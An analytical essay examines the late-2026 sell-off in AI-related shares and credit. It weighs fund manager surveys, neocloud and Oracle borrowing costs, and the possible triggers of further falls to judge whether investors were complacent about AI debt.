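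Krishna counted $462 billion of AI-related financing in 2026, up from $173 billion in 2025. *‘Not everybody always wins’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the Bank of England had put AI debt at about $450 billion by 1 October. These two totals probably cover different kinds of financing, so the small gap between them is not good evidence that borrowing almost stopped in the next two months. *The Economist* counted nearly $850 billion by mid-October because it included power utilities and the rest of the supply chain.

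Neoclouds had lost 51% of their market value since late September, while analysts kept raising forecasts of the companies' revenue. Krishna concluded that investors were worried about the companies' debts, not about demand for their services. This is probably right, but the revenue forecasts are weaker evidence than they appear. A neocloud earns the revenue in its contracts only if it finishes the data centers, and it can't finish them without the financing that investors were refusing. If neoclouds remain unable to sell bonds, analysts will have to cut those forecasts even if every customer still wants the computing power.

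The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, is the most authoritative warning of wider contagion. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and thought that trouble in one market was increasingly likely to spread to another. It estimated that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate issuance, and expected AI companies to need even more money in 2027. It also warned that in a more severe shock, investors with large losses on shares might have to sell government bonds as well.

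The committee's account of events so far was much less alarming. It said hedge funds had made some price falls worse by reducing their borrowing, but spillovers between markets had been limited and the British financial system had been resilient. This is compatible with its forecast of contagion, because a central bank's job is to warn about dangers before they arrive.

Up to 6 December, the trouble had spread in order of indebtedness. Investors turned first against neoclouds, then demanded more to lend to data center developers and Oracle, and barely changed their view of Microsoft. If the trouble had spread to borrowers generally, Microsoft's credit spread would also have risen sharply, and sound companies with no connection to AI would have struggled to borrow. The average junk yield reached an 18-month high in October, but this is weak evidence of a wider panic because government bond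 yields had also risen.

Altmann was right that the neoclouds' borrowing difficulties would spread, since they had already reached Oracle, a large company in the S&P 500. But they would threaten the profits of the whole index only if lenders began to treat the biggest buyers of chips the same way.

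## Whether investors were complacent

By October 2026, lenders had already reacted to AI companies' debts, so Altmann's charge of denial was really about shareholders. It amounts to a charge of complacency, which means holding a risky position while giving too little weight to a known danger. Investors who don't know of the danger, or who accept it for a fair return, are not complacent in this sense.

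### What the 60% can show

Suppose an AI share costs $100. In a year it will be worth $125 if AI companies can keep borrowing and $50 if they can't. Three investors who own it disagree about how likely a collapse in borrowing is:

| Investor | Chance of a collapse | Expected price in a year | "Is AI financing a problem?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has not thought about it | 0% | $125 | Probably no |
| Knows of it but thinks it very unlikely | 5% | $121 | Yes or no |
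| Takes it seriously but likes the return | 20% | $110 | Yes |

Long-term US government bonds yielded about 5% at the time. The share's expected return is higher as long as the chance of a collapse is below about 27%, so all three investors keep the share.

A yes-or-no question would not distinguish these investors. Complacency means underestimating the chance of a collapse, and a yes or no doesn't reveal an investor's estimate. The investor who had not thought about financing might also answer yes, because the question suggests a problem. The 60% in Barclays' survey could therefore be mostly careful investors or mostly complacent ones. If the true chance of a collapse were 40%, the share's expected price would be $95, and even the investor who said 20% would have underestimated the danger.

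The 40% who saw no problem may have thought the trouble would stay with a few small companies that had borrowed too much. An investor who thought this had noticed the neoclouds' difficulties and could still honestly answer no. The view was reasonable in October, but it turned out to be too optimistic about Oracle and roughly right about Microsoft.

A figure above 60% might not have been reassuring either. If 90% of investors had seen a problem but kept all their AI shares, Altmann's case would have been stronger.

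Barclays could collect more useful evidence in two ways. It could ask the same investors the same question every few months to see whether concern was growing as borrowing got harder. It could also match each investor's answer to what that investor owns, because separate totals don't show how many investors both see a problem and own more AI shares than usual. If 60% do the first and 50% do the second, the proportion doing both could be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

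In Bloomberg's Markets Pulse poll of 149 people in the autumn of 2025, more than two-thirds expected AI to keep lifting company results, and about as many thought the returns didn't justify what companies were spending on it, according to OODAloop's *Companies Overpaying for AI Add to Bubble Risks, Survey Shows*. At least a third must have held both views. The S&P 500 went on to gain about 12% in the first ten months of 2026. This evidence alone doesn't justify calling those respondents complacent, because they had seen a problem with the spending and still expected profits to rise.

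### Bank of America's monthly survey

Bank of America has surveyed fund managers every month for decades. It repeats many questions and also asks managers what they hold. This makes its survey much better evidence than Barclays' 60%, though Bank of America publishes totals and doesn't match individual answers to holdings.

The November survey covered 169 managers who together ran $461 billion, according to *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (John, 2026). *Fund Managers Cut Technology Overweight to 12% Amid AI Spending Concerns* (EconoTimes, 2026) also gives a larger total of 193 managers with $526 billion, probably because some answered only the regional questions. These professionals ran an average of nearly $3 billion each. The survey leaves out small investors, who were still buying in mid-November.

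One of its main measures is the net overweight. A manager is overweight in technology if technology makes up more of the fund than of its benchmark, the index used to judge the fund's performance. The net overweight is the percentage of managers who are overweight minus the percentage who are underweight. If 50% are overweight and 13% are underweight, the net overweight is 37%. This doesn't mean that technology makes up 37% of their assets (东方财富网, *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅*, 2026).

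The survey also asks managers to name the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. The August results below come from a Chinese news report, *美银全球基金经理调查* (许, 2026), and most of the September results come from another, *美银基金经理调查* (卜, 2026). The October and November results come mainly from 金融界's *美银调查：超配科技股的基金经理比例升至37%* (2026) and a Russian report, Коммерсантъ's *Bank of America* (2026).

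| | August | September | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biggest tail risk is an AI bubble | 32% | 28% | 23% | 34% |
| Biggest tail risk is a disorderly rise in bond yields | 27% | 33% | 31% | 13% |
| Net overweight in technology | not given | 30% | 37% | 12% |
| Net overweight in shares | 56% | 49% | 44% | 41% |
| Cash as a share of assets | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

The figures up to October make the managers look complacent. Neocloud shares began to slide at the end of September, yet in the survey of 2 to 8 October fewer managers named an AI bubble as the biggest danger than in either of the previous two months. Their net overweight in technology was the highest since August 2020.

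But managers could name only one biggest risk, and in September a third of them chose a surge in bond yields, as Investment Week's *Fund managers view spike in bond yields as biggest tail risk* (2026) also reported. A manager who came to fear yields more than an AI bubble would have stopped naming the bubble, even if he feared it as much as before. The October survey also came only about a week after the neoclouds' shares began to fall, and before the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 15%.

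Some of the monthly changes may also be due to chance. If each month's managers were a random sample, a change of less than about nine or ten percentage points in a single answer, or about 15 points in the net overweight, could easily be noise. The rise in the net overweight from 30% to 37% is weak evidence that managers were becoming more enthusiastic, but the fall to 12% is too large to be chance. Many of the same managers probably answer every month, which would make the changes somewhat more reliable than these thresholds imply.

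That 25-point fall was the largest one-month drop since June 2006. It could have come from about 42 of the 169 managers moving from overweight to their benchmark, or from half as many going straight from overweight to underweight. The figure doesn't measure how much any of them sold.

Managers were also asked whether any hyperscaler would cut its capex. The share who expected no hyperscaler to announce a cut in 2026 rose from 61% in July to 71% in August and 79% in September, when only 14% expected a cut. By November, the question covered the next six months instead, so the answers can't be compared directly with September's. A manager who expected a cut in February 2027 would have answered no in September and yes in November. Коммерсантъ reports that the share who expected a cut within six months rose from 30% in October to 52% in November, which is still a big change in one month.

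These managers knew about the financing risk long before the podcast. When Bank of America asked in August for the most likely source of a systemic credit event, meaning a default or similar shock that damages the wider financial system, the most common answer was hyperscalers' AI capex, at 38%. It was also the top answer in July. Its share rose to 42% in September, according to 金融界's *美银9月全球基金经理调查：头号风险转向债市* (2026).

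In September, 79% of respondents expected no cut in capex and 42% thought capex was the likeliest cause of a credit event, so at least 21% must have given both answers. The two answers fit together quite well, although 许 had already described the August results as a contradiction, with investors afraid of a bubble but unwilling to sell. A credit event is more likely if hyperscalers keep borrowing to spend than if they stop, and a manager can name the likeliest cause of a credit event without believing that one is likely.

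Rijo quotes Altmann as describing a bullish consensus among investors forced to choose with a "gun to their head". He was probably right about what they would choose, but a forced choice hides a lot of doubt. In Bank of America's October survey, 45% of managers expected an AI bubble in 2027 and 42% did not. Nobody outside the bank can tell whether the managers who expected a bubble were the ones who owned the most technology shares. At least 37% were overweight in technology, and 37 and 45 add up to less than 100, so the two groups may not have overlapped at all.

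### Why Bank of America saw too little fear

By November, managers again named an AI bubble most often as the biggest tail risk, at 34%. A credit event at a hyperscaler came second, at 31%, so almost two-thirds of managers chose a danger from AI. A record 38% thought companies were investing too much, according to John. Only 16% wanted companies to increase their capital spending, while 42% wanted them to strengthen their balance sheets.

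The bank's strategists, led by Michael Hartnett, wrote "Euphoria on boom & AI over," but they did not think it was time to buy. According to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026), a report for hedge fund investors, they saw too little fear to trigger a contrarian buy signal.

A contrarian buys when other investors are frightened, on the theory that most people who want to sell have already done so. Three results suggested to the bank that this point was still some way off:

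- Managers held only 3.6% of their assets in cash. The bank treats 4% or less as a signal to sell, because managers with little cash can't buy much more, and they have to sell shares if clients ask for their money back.
- They were still net overweight in technology. In the past, the best times to buy technology shares came when managers were underweight.
- Only 3% predicted a recession.

Most managers seem to have moved money out of technology and into other investments. Their cash holdings fell from 3.9%, whereas managers who were frightened of the whole market would have kept the money from their technology sales in cash. They held more bonds than in October, relative to their benchmarks, and their net overweight in shares fell by only three points.

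The cash rule is better understood as a measure of mood than of buying power, because managers with $461 billion would need to sell less than $2 billion of assets to raise cash from 3.6% to 4%. It is also a poor guide to timing. In February 2026 cash was no higher than August's 3.5%, so the rule gave a "sell" signal then too, yet by mid-May the S&P 500 was up 10% for the year.

A bigger difficulty is that Bank of America and Altmann mean different things by "too little fear". The bank compares managers' mood with their mood at earlier market turning points. It can find too little fear for a good buying opportunity even if managers have judged the danger from AI debt correctly. Its finding supports a forecast that prices could fall further but gives only limited support to the claim that investors were complacent.

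The 3% is the most relevant of the three results. Rajadhyaksha at Barclays and Aberdeen Investments both thought that an AI collapse would seriously harm the American economy, and Aberdeen forecast a recession. If managers agreed, almost none of them could have expected such a collapse soon. They may have been right, since a tail risk is unlikely by definition. But if they thought AI could collapse while the economy carried on as usual, they were counting on an outcome these forecasters considered improbable.

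### What investors did with their money

Trades are better evidence of what investors believe than survey answers, because investors risk money when they trade. Barclays' October study found that institutional investors had been selling chip shares for several months, according to 李. They sold while analysts were raising profit forecasts and chipmakers' power to charge high prices was at its strongest in years. 李 suggests that some of them wanted to depend less on continued growth.

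This is weaker evidence against complacency than it seems, because a fund may sell a share that has risen without changing its mind about the company. Suppose a fund holds $10 million of chip shares in a $100 million portfolio, and they double while everything else stays the same. Chips are now $20 million out of $110 million, or 18%. To get back to 10%, the fund has to sell $9 million of them, nearly half its holding, even if its managers are as enthusiastic about chips as before.

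The selling also seems to conflict with Bank of America's October survey, in which managers were more overweight in technology than a month before. Both can be true, because technology includes software companies as well as chipmakers, and a manager can sell many chip shares and remain overweight. Barclays' data may also cover different institutions from the survey. Somebody bought every share the institutions sold, so the sales can't show that investors as a whole had become cautious.

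The S&P 500 fell about 1% in October, but Sohn (2026) calculates in *How the AI Giants Made the Stock Market Look Weaker* that an investor who had put the same amount into each of its companies would have gained about 5%. That was the widest gap since April 2009, and it grew in early November. The ordinary index weights each company by its market value. In Sohn's example, when a company worth $3 trillion falls by 10%, it loses $300 billion, and ten companies worth $30 billion each would have to double to make up for it. The equal-weighted version puts about 20 cents of every $100 into each company, so one very large company hardly affects it.

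A rough calculation shows how badly the largest companies must have done. The ten largest make up about 40% of the index. If the other 60% gained 5% on average, they added three percentage points, and the ten largest must have taken away four for the index to end up 1% lower:

−4 ÷ 0.40 = −10%

A fall of about 10% in a month is large for companies of that size. Altmann recorded the podcast three days before the end of that month, so shareholders were already marking down some of the biggest AI companies. This is strong evidence that they were not ignoring the danger altogether.

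The 5% gain elsewhere is harder to interpret. Good quarterly results explain some of it, and investors who sell AI shares have to put the money somewhere. But if those investors had expected trouble at AI companies to spread to the rest of the economy, they would have had little reason to pay more for banks, retailers and manufacturers. They may have considered the risk carefully and concluded that the trouble would stay within AI, or they may have been complacent and never considered how it might spread.

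Bond prices had the same pattern, with lenders charging Oracle heavily for the risk of AI debt but asking little extra from companies outside AI. In October, insuring $100 of Oracle's debt against default cost about $3 a year, according to Sohn. If lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, that price would cover a 5% chance of default each year, which is high for a company that still had an investment-grade rating. Yet in early November, most other high-quality companies could borrow at some of the smallest premiums over government bonds in decades.

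### How well the charge holds up

Professional investors almost certainly knew about the danger. *Banks are pulling back* (Mills, 2026) reports that by 16 October financiers were saying openly that AI spending might not pay off.

It is harder to decide whether managers underrated the danger or accepted it for a fair return. Some evidence suggests that they compared shares with the alternatives. In October, 37% of the managers Bank of America surveyed said they would move money from shares to bonds if the yield on ten-year US government bonds reached 6%, and 19% had already started to do so. But the question was about bond yields, so managers could answer it without considering AI companies' debts.

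The managers' actions in November are stronger evidence of complacency. Suppose a manager held AI shares in October because he had carefully estimated the financing risk and thought the expected return made up for it. If the shares then got cheaper and his estimates stayed the same, the expected return would rise and he should want to buy more. Instead, after prices fell, managers made their largest cut to technology in 20 years. They must have decided that the danger was greater, or the likely profits smaller, than they had thought a month earlier.

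That could be because they had been complacent, or because they had learned something new. The midterm elections took place between the two surveys, and the results made politicians more likely to restrict data centers. A manager who sold for that reason had not necessarily misjudged anything in October. But the election alone doesn't explain well why 31% of managers named a hyperscaler credit event as the biggest tail risk in November. Most of the evidence about AI companies' debts was already public in October, so some managers had probably given it too little weight. According to 金融界's summary of Barclays' 1 December note, investors had concentrated so heavily in AI that the selling was violent once it began, as one would expect if many had left themselves little room for error.

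The strongest case that investors were complacent concerns contagion. Shareholders marked down the AI giants and lenders raised Oracle's borrowing costs, but the prices of other companies' shares and bonds reflected little risk that the trouble would spread, and only 3% of fund managers predicted a recession. Up to early December, the borrowing trouble had spread little, which mostly justified that confidence. The confidence would look like complacency if a cut in hyperscalers' capex then damaged companies outside AI. About half of the same managers expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months, though not necessarily a large one.

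## What could end the denial, and what the November 2026 sell-off showed

Investors can know about a danger for months and act only when an event forces them to. Forecasters have suggested at least six events that could force holders of AI shares to act, and several had happened, fully or in part, by early December.

### Six possible triggers

Tighter credit is the trigger closest to Altmann's argument, since he treated the neoclouds' borrowing trouble as an early warning. The podcast's description, which Rijo quotes, also lists "if AI is really immune to interest rates" as a topic, but that doesn't show that Altmann expected rates to end the denial. Other people made the case for rates and for the remaining four triggers.

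A neocloud that can't borrow cancels a fairly small number of chip orders. The damage would be much greater if lenders also became less willing to lend to the companies that buy most of the chips. Investors would probably see this first in Oracle's credit spread, and later in the spreads of Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon.

A capex cut by a hyperscaler would be more direct, because chipmakers would lose orders at once and investors would wonder which customer was next. *AI narrative faces ‘what-if’ risks as valuations stretch, Barclays warns* gives Barclays' October 2025 figures for the case Krishna also considered, in which data center capex falls 20% over two years instead of growing 30% a year. S&P 500 profits would be 3% to 4% lower in 2026 and up to 1.5% lower in 2027. Barclays expected valuations to fall more, with investors paying 10% to 13% less for each dollar of the index's profit.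 If the two years' losses add up, the index would fall by roughly 13% to 18%, mostly because investors would be more pessimistic about later years.

Chipmakers could also miss profit forecasts while their customers keep spending, for example because new factories push prices down. Barclays' strategists identified this as their main risk. Capital Economics, a research firm, warned in June that investors' expectations for future earnings were becoming unrealistic, Fortune (2026) reported. The first sign would probably be analysts cutting their 2027 forecasts for Nvidia and Micron.

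Higher interest rates make distant profits worth less today. An investor who wants a return of 5% a year will pay $61 for a profit of $100 due in ten years. At 6% the same profit is worth $56, or 9% less, while a profit due next year loses only about 1% of its value. In April the strategist Mike Wilson argued that central bank policy was the main danger left for shares, according to Fortune (2026). He was watching for Treasury yields to rise back above 4.50%, a level that had led investors to pay lower multiples of earnings in the past.

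Eisman said governments might stop data center construction. A moratorium, or temporary ban on new projects, would leave developers with land and customers but no permits.

The last trigger is a disappointing share offering by a large AI company. AI laboratories need outside money to pay for computing, so a weak offering would reduce what they could spend. It would also set a public price for a business that only private investors had valued. In June, a report that OpenAI might delay its offering until 2027 helped push share prices down. Even a successful offering would lead some buyers to sell other AI shares to pay for it.

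### Alphabet and Microsoft report

On 28 October, the day of Altmann's interview, the S&P 500 closed at 7,743.98 and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite at 26,549.85, according to EconoTimes' *Stocks Rise Ahead of Big Tech Results* (2026). The Nasdaq was about 4% below its record close of 6 October.

Alphabet and Microsoft published their results that evening. Revenue rose 103% from a year earlier at Google Cloud and 48% at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. But Alphabet missed analysts' forecasts for both revenue and profit (Wheatley, 2026, *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*). Its shares dropped 10%, which BFM Bourse's *La croissance d'Alphabet dans la recherche en ligne manque les attentes* linked to weak growth in search. Microsoft's shares gained about 3% after the close, according to Baystreet.ca's *Why Microsoft Is Up, Alphabet and ServiceNow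 Are Down*.

Alphabet's shares fell even though its cloud business had just doubled, which suggests investors were not mainly worried about demand for computing. Search advertising pays for much of Alphabet's capex, so if it grows more slowly, Alphabet has to borrow more or build less. A simpler explanation is that search is Alphabet's largest business, and shares usually fall when a company's largest business disappoints.

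Neither Alphabet nor Microsoft gave investors a reason to expect a capex cut. Miller (2026) described rising infrastructure spending at both companies in *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*.

### The midterm elections and the fall of 5 November

On 3 November Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships. Voters also passed most of the 41 ballot measures to slow data center construction, according to Gioino (2026), in *Wall Street’s best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day*.

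Shares rose at first. On 4 November the S&P 500 gained 1.6%, to 7,688.62, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had its best post-midterm day in 44 years. Oil prices had dropped more than 8%, and investors seemed to hope that divided government would mean steadier policy. Some of the largest technology companies rose, but shares in companies that supply data centers were already falling. The power producer Vistra lost 14%, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment, lost 13%.

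The selling reached Asia overnight, and South Korea's KOSPI fell more than 5%. On 5 November the Nasdaq fell 5.5%, its worst day since April 2025, leaving it nearly 12% below its record, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). It closed at 24,315, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). The S&P 500 fell 4.4% to about 7,350.

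CBS News' *Stocks crater as investors recoil from tech companies amid AI risks* (2026) also linked the fall to the Democrats' victories. The link is plausible, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) cautions that market coverage did not show that the election was the only cause. Worries about AI companies' valuations and financing had begun weeks earlier.

The individual share price falls help to distinguish these explanations. AMD fell 17% and CoreWeave 10%, although AMD has far less debt for its size. Nebius lost 15%, Nvidia 9%, and Amazon and Alphabet 2.2% each. If investors had mainly feared defaults that day, CoreWeave should have fallen further than AMD, so the pattern better fits a fear of lost chip orders. Debt mattered more over the whole month, because CoreWeave and Nebius had each lost at least half their value since the Nasdaq's record.

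The selling was also limited to parts of the stock market. Over the two days after the election, the S&P 500 fell about 3%, while the Dow was almost unchanged. Even on 5 November, four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose, including makers of household staples.

### Whether building delays help or hurt

Several newly elected governors had proposed pausing data center projects. Barclays' strategists thought this posed little risk to 2027, because builders had already started on about 70% to 80% of the US capacity that could be delivered that year, according to 金融界. They acknowledged that pauses might matter more after that. UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put at risk around 30% of the capacity expected to be added in 2028.

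Rajadhyaksha also argued that some delay might benefit technology companies by limiting overbuilding, MarketWatch reported. This makes sense for companies that already own working data centers, because if competitors can't get permits, computing power stays scarce and its price holds up. That may be why shares in some of the largest technology companies rose on 4 November while their suppliers' shares fell.

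The objection is that delaying a data center also delays its chip purchases and revenue. Builders order chips before a site opens, so delays to 2028 projects could reduce chip sales in 2027. Suppose builders buy chips a year ahead and plan 100 data centers for 2027 and 140 for 2028. Chip orders should then grow 40% in 2027. If moratoria stop 30% of the 2028 projects, only 98 remain, and chip orders fall 2%. Much of the capex that Barclays expects in the second half of 2027 presumably pays for sites that will open in 2028.

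This example is harsher than the likely outcome. UBS estimated the capacity at risk, which is more than it would expect builders to lose. Developers can also move projects to other states or abroad. But the example shows why a sound 2027 construction pipeline doesn't fully protect chipmakers' 2027 profits.

Delay is also much harder on builders that have borrowed, because they owe interest before their customers start paying. Gioino notes that a permitting slowdown in Texas would hurt companies such as CoreWeave before it hurt the hyperscalers that are their main customers. Rajadhyaksha's argument is therefore a good reason to own hyperscalers' shares, but it does little to show that S&P 500 profits will grow on schedule.

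### Anthropic's offering

After the fall on 5 November, some analysts wondered whether Anthropic would have to delay its share offering. The offering went ahead at a record $81.3 billion. Knab (2026) wrote in *Two views of the AI trade* that by 20 November it had failed to lift markets.

The offering was about half the size of the four hyperscalers' second-quarter capex and more than three times the size of all AI debt issued worldwide in September. Investors who put that much money into one AI laboratory still had faith in AI. They were willing to buy a share of a leading company's profits, while lenders, who earn only interest however well a borrower does, were refusing to lend to neoclouds.

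A record share sale would normally encourage investors, but Anthropic's didn't lift the rest of the market, possibly because buyers sold other technology shares to make room for it. In April, Fortune had pointed to the small number of new offerings as a reassuring difference from the dot-com boom, when about 500 American companies went public in a single year. Anthropic's offering weakened that reassurance, although one enormous sale by a company with large revenue is very different from hundreds of sales by companies with almost none.

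### The crisis over Nvidia's leadership

Later in November, Nvidia had no settled chief executive. In Epsilon Theory's *The Day the Music Died* (2026), the investment commentator Ben Hunt connects the crisis with the issue of Nvidia chips going to China, and describes a complete change of position by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in television interviews on Sunday 22 November. The next morning Hunt still didn't know whether Jensen Huang would return. On 24 November investors were already discussing Huang's return, and he was back by 1 December.

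Hunt thinks the government wanted Huang back because Nvidia's cash could keep the AI build-out going. He argues that funding it through Nvidia would be politically easier than setting up an emergency Treasury program like those of the 2008 financial crisis. He expected this "political backstop" to produce a technology rally of at least 10%, and he changed his model portfolio to profit from one.

The theory about motives is speculative, because Hunt infers a plan from a change of tone on television. The financial point is more useful. Nvidia, the largest chipmaker, already invests in customers such as Nebius. If it supported more of them, fewer neoclouds would run out of money and a sudden credit crisis would be less likely. But Nvidia would be more exposed to its customers, so its shareholders would bear more of the losses if demand for AI disappointed.

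The crisis seems to have hurt the S&P 500 more than the election did. In mid-November, Krishna's team at Barclays published a target of 8,700, which was 15% above the index. The index was therefore at about 7,570, having recovered to around its election-day level. According to 金融界's summary, Krishna later wrote that the selling had pushed the S&P 500 into a correction after the election and Nvidia's crisis. If he meant the usual fall of at least 10%, the index must have dropped to roughly 7,000.

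The market rebounded after Huang's return, but investors distrusted the rebound. On 24 November the investor Joe Terranova argued that the market was dismissing good news about AI, including Huang's return, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Halftime Report* (2026). Rick Rieder, a senior investor at the asset manager BlackRock, said the rebound did not mean the danger had passed, citing uncertainty over trade, chip development and data center construction.

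### Where shares and triggers stood in early December

Shares fell again on 4 December. Xinhua reported the Nasdaq at 24,187 in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens...* (2026). The strategists' targets that Ro collected imply that the S&P 500 closed at about 7,300.

| Close | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite | Nasdaq's fall from its 6 October record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October | 7,744 | 26,550 | about 4% |
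| 5 November | about 7,350 | 24,315 | nearly 12% |
| 4 December | about 7,300 | 24,187 | a little over 12% |

Both indexes ended the period within about 1% of their 5 November closes. Chip shares did much worse, with the PHLX index losing a quarter of its value over October and November.

By then, the six triggers stood as follows:

| Trigger | Sign to watch | By 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| A hyperscaler cuts capex | Spending plans in quarterly results | Had not occurred |
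| Chip earnings miss forecasts | Analysts cut 2027 estimates | No general miss |
| Interest rates rise | Treasury yields above 4.50% | Occurred before the interview |
| Governments halt building | New state laws and refused permits | Partly occurred |
| A large AI offering disappoints | A delayed or shrunken sale, or no lift to other shares | Partly occurred, at most |
| Credit closes to stronger borrowers | Wider spreads at Oracle, then Microsoft | Partly occurred |

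Interest rates are the clearest case. Ten-year Treasury yields had briefly passed 5.30% in mid-October, far above Wilson's threshold. At the end of that month the S&P 500 was still up about 12% for the year, but profits had grown almost 30%, so investors were paying roughly 14% less for each dollar of profit. Wilson had warned of this kind of fall in valuations, which rising profits largely hid from anyone who looked only at the index.

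Building restrictions and tighter credit had each taken partial effect. Voters and governors had acted or promised to act against new projects, but work continued on existing sites. Lenders had turned against Oracle but had barely changed their view of Microsoft.

The capex and chip-profit triggers would damage S&P 500 profits most directly. Neither had occurred, but there were small warnings of both. Qualcomm and Arm, whose chip designs go mainly into phones, each fell about 11% on 5 November after weaker technology results. The same day, The Straits Times carried a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening its oversight of some data center projects by Nebius, IREN and Nscale. A customer that doubts its suppliers can deliver might tighten oversight before reducing its orders, though closer oversight is not itself a spending cut.

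### A burst bubble or a lower price

Thoelcke (2026), in *Wall Street's Loudest Voices Split on Whether the AI Trade Is Finished*, described two camps the morning after the November fall. One thought the boom was delayed and saw a chance to buy at a discount. The other warned that AI spending could stop suddenly, with nothing else ready to support the market.

Barclays' researchers were in the first camp. Rajadhyaksha called the mood in November "mid-cycle fear", not the end of a bubble. Ted Parkhill, who runs Incline Investment Management, was sure AI would transform the world but didn't think every AI share was worth its price. An investor with this view can sell heavily and still believe in the technology. Even the fund managers who sharply cut their technology holdings in November mostly moved the money into other investments.

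Others thought the bubble had already burst. Altmann acknowledged in October that some commentators were saying so, though he would not say so himself. The claim appeared in the title of a 20 November episode of the investment podcast The Compound and Friends, *The AI Bubble Already Popped*. Four days later, Josh Brown, one of the podcast's hosts, still argued for owning hyperscalers, while avoiding chipmakers. He noted that the Magnificent Seven traded at 18.8 times expected earnings, their lowest multiple since late 2018.

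In *The AI Selloff Is a Debt Story*, published on 30 October, Diamandis (2026) described a slow deflation and predicted that the real correction was still to come and might take 30% off prices in a single day. One company's shares could fall that far in a day, but the S&P 500 could not, because American exchanges stop trading for the day once the index has fallen 20%.

Whether a bubble had burst depends on whether it was in AI stocks or the broader market. Neoclouds had lost half their value in two months and Nvidia had fallen by almost as much from its record, which was far worse than a correction for people who owned those shares. But the autumn sell-off had left the S&P 500 only about 1% below its late-June level. That level was about 7,370, based on a Capital Economics forecast at the time that the index would rise 12% to 8,250 by the end of 2026, before collapsing to 6,500 by the end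 of 2027.

Valuations also cast doubt on the idea that denial ended in November. According to 金融界's summary of Barclays' research, the S&P 500's valuation fell 13% relative to that of its equal-weighted version over the six months to mid-November, the largest such drop since the pandemic. Investors had therefore been lowering the price they would pay for the largest companies' profits since about May, while profits were rising fast and before most of the borrowing trouble appeared. Many shareholders had become more cautious by the time Altmann accused them of denial.

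Answers to Bank of America's November survey suggest that the sell-off changed what professional investors thought about debt. They still believed that customers want more computing power. They also still believed that AI's troubles wouldn't spread beyond AI, though some investors had begun to insure against being wrong. In late November, options traders were buying contracts that would pay off only if bank and other financial shares fell by about 7% by 18 December.

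The evidence up to early December therefore suggests that prices fell while investors mostly stayed bullish. No capex cut has yet tested that belief. The next test will probably come in late January and early February, when hyperscalers usually publish results.
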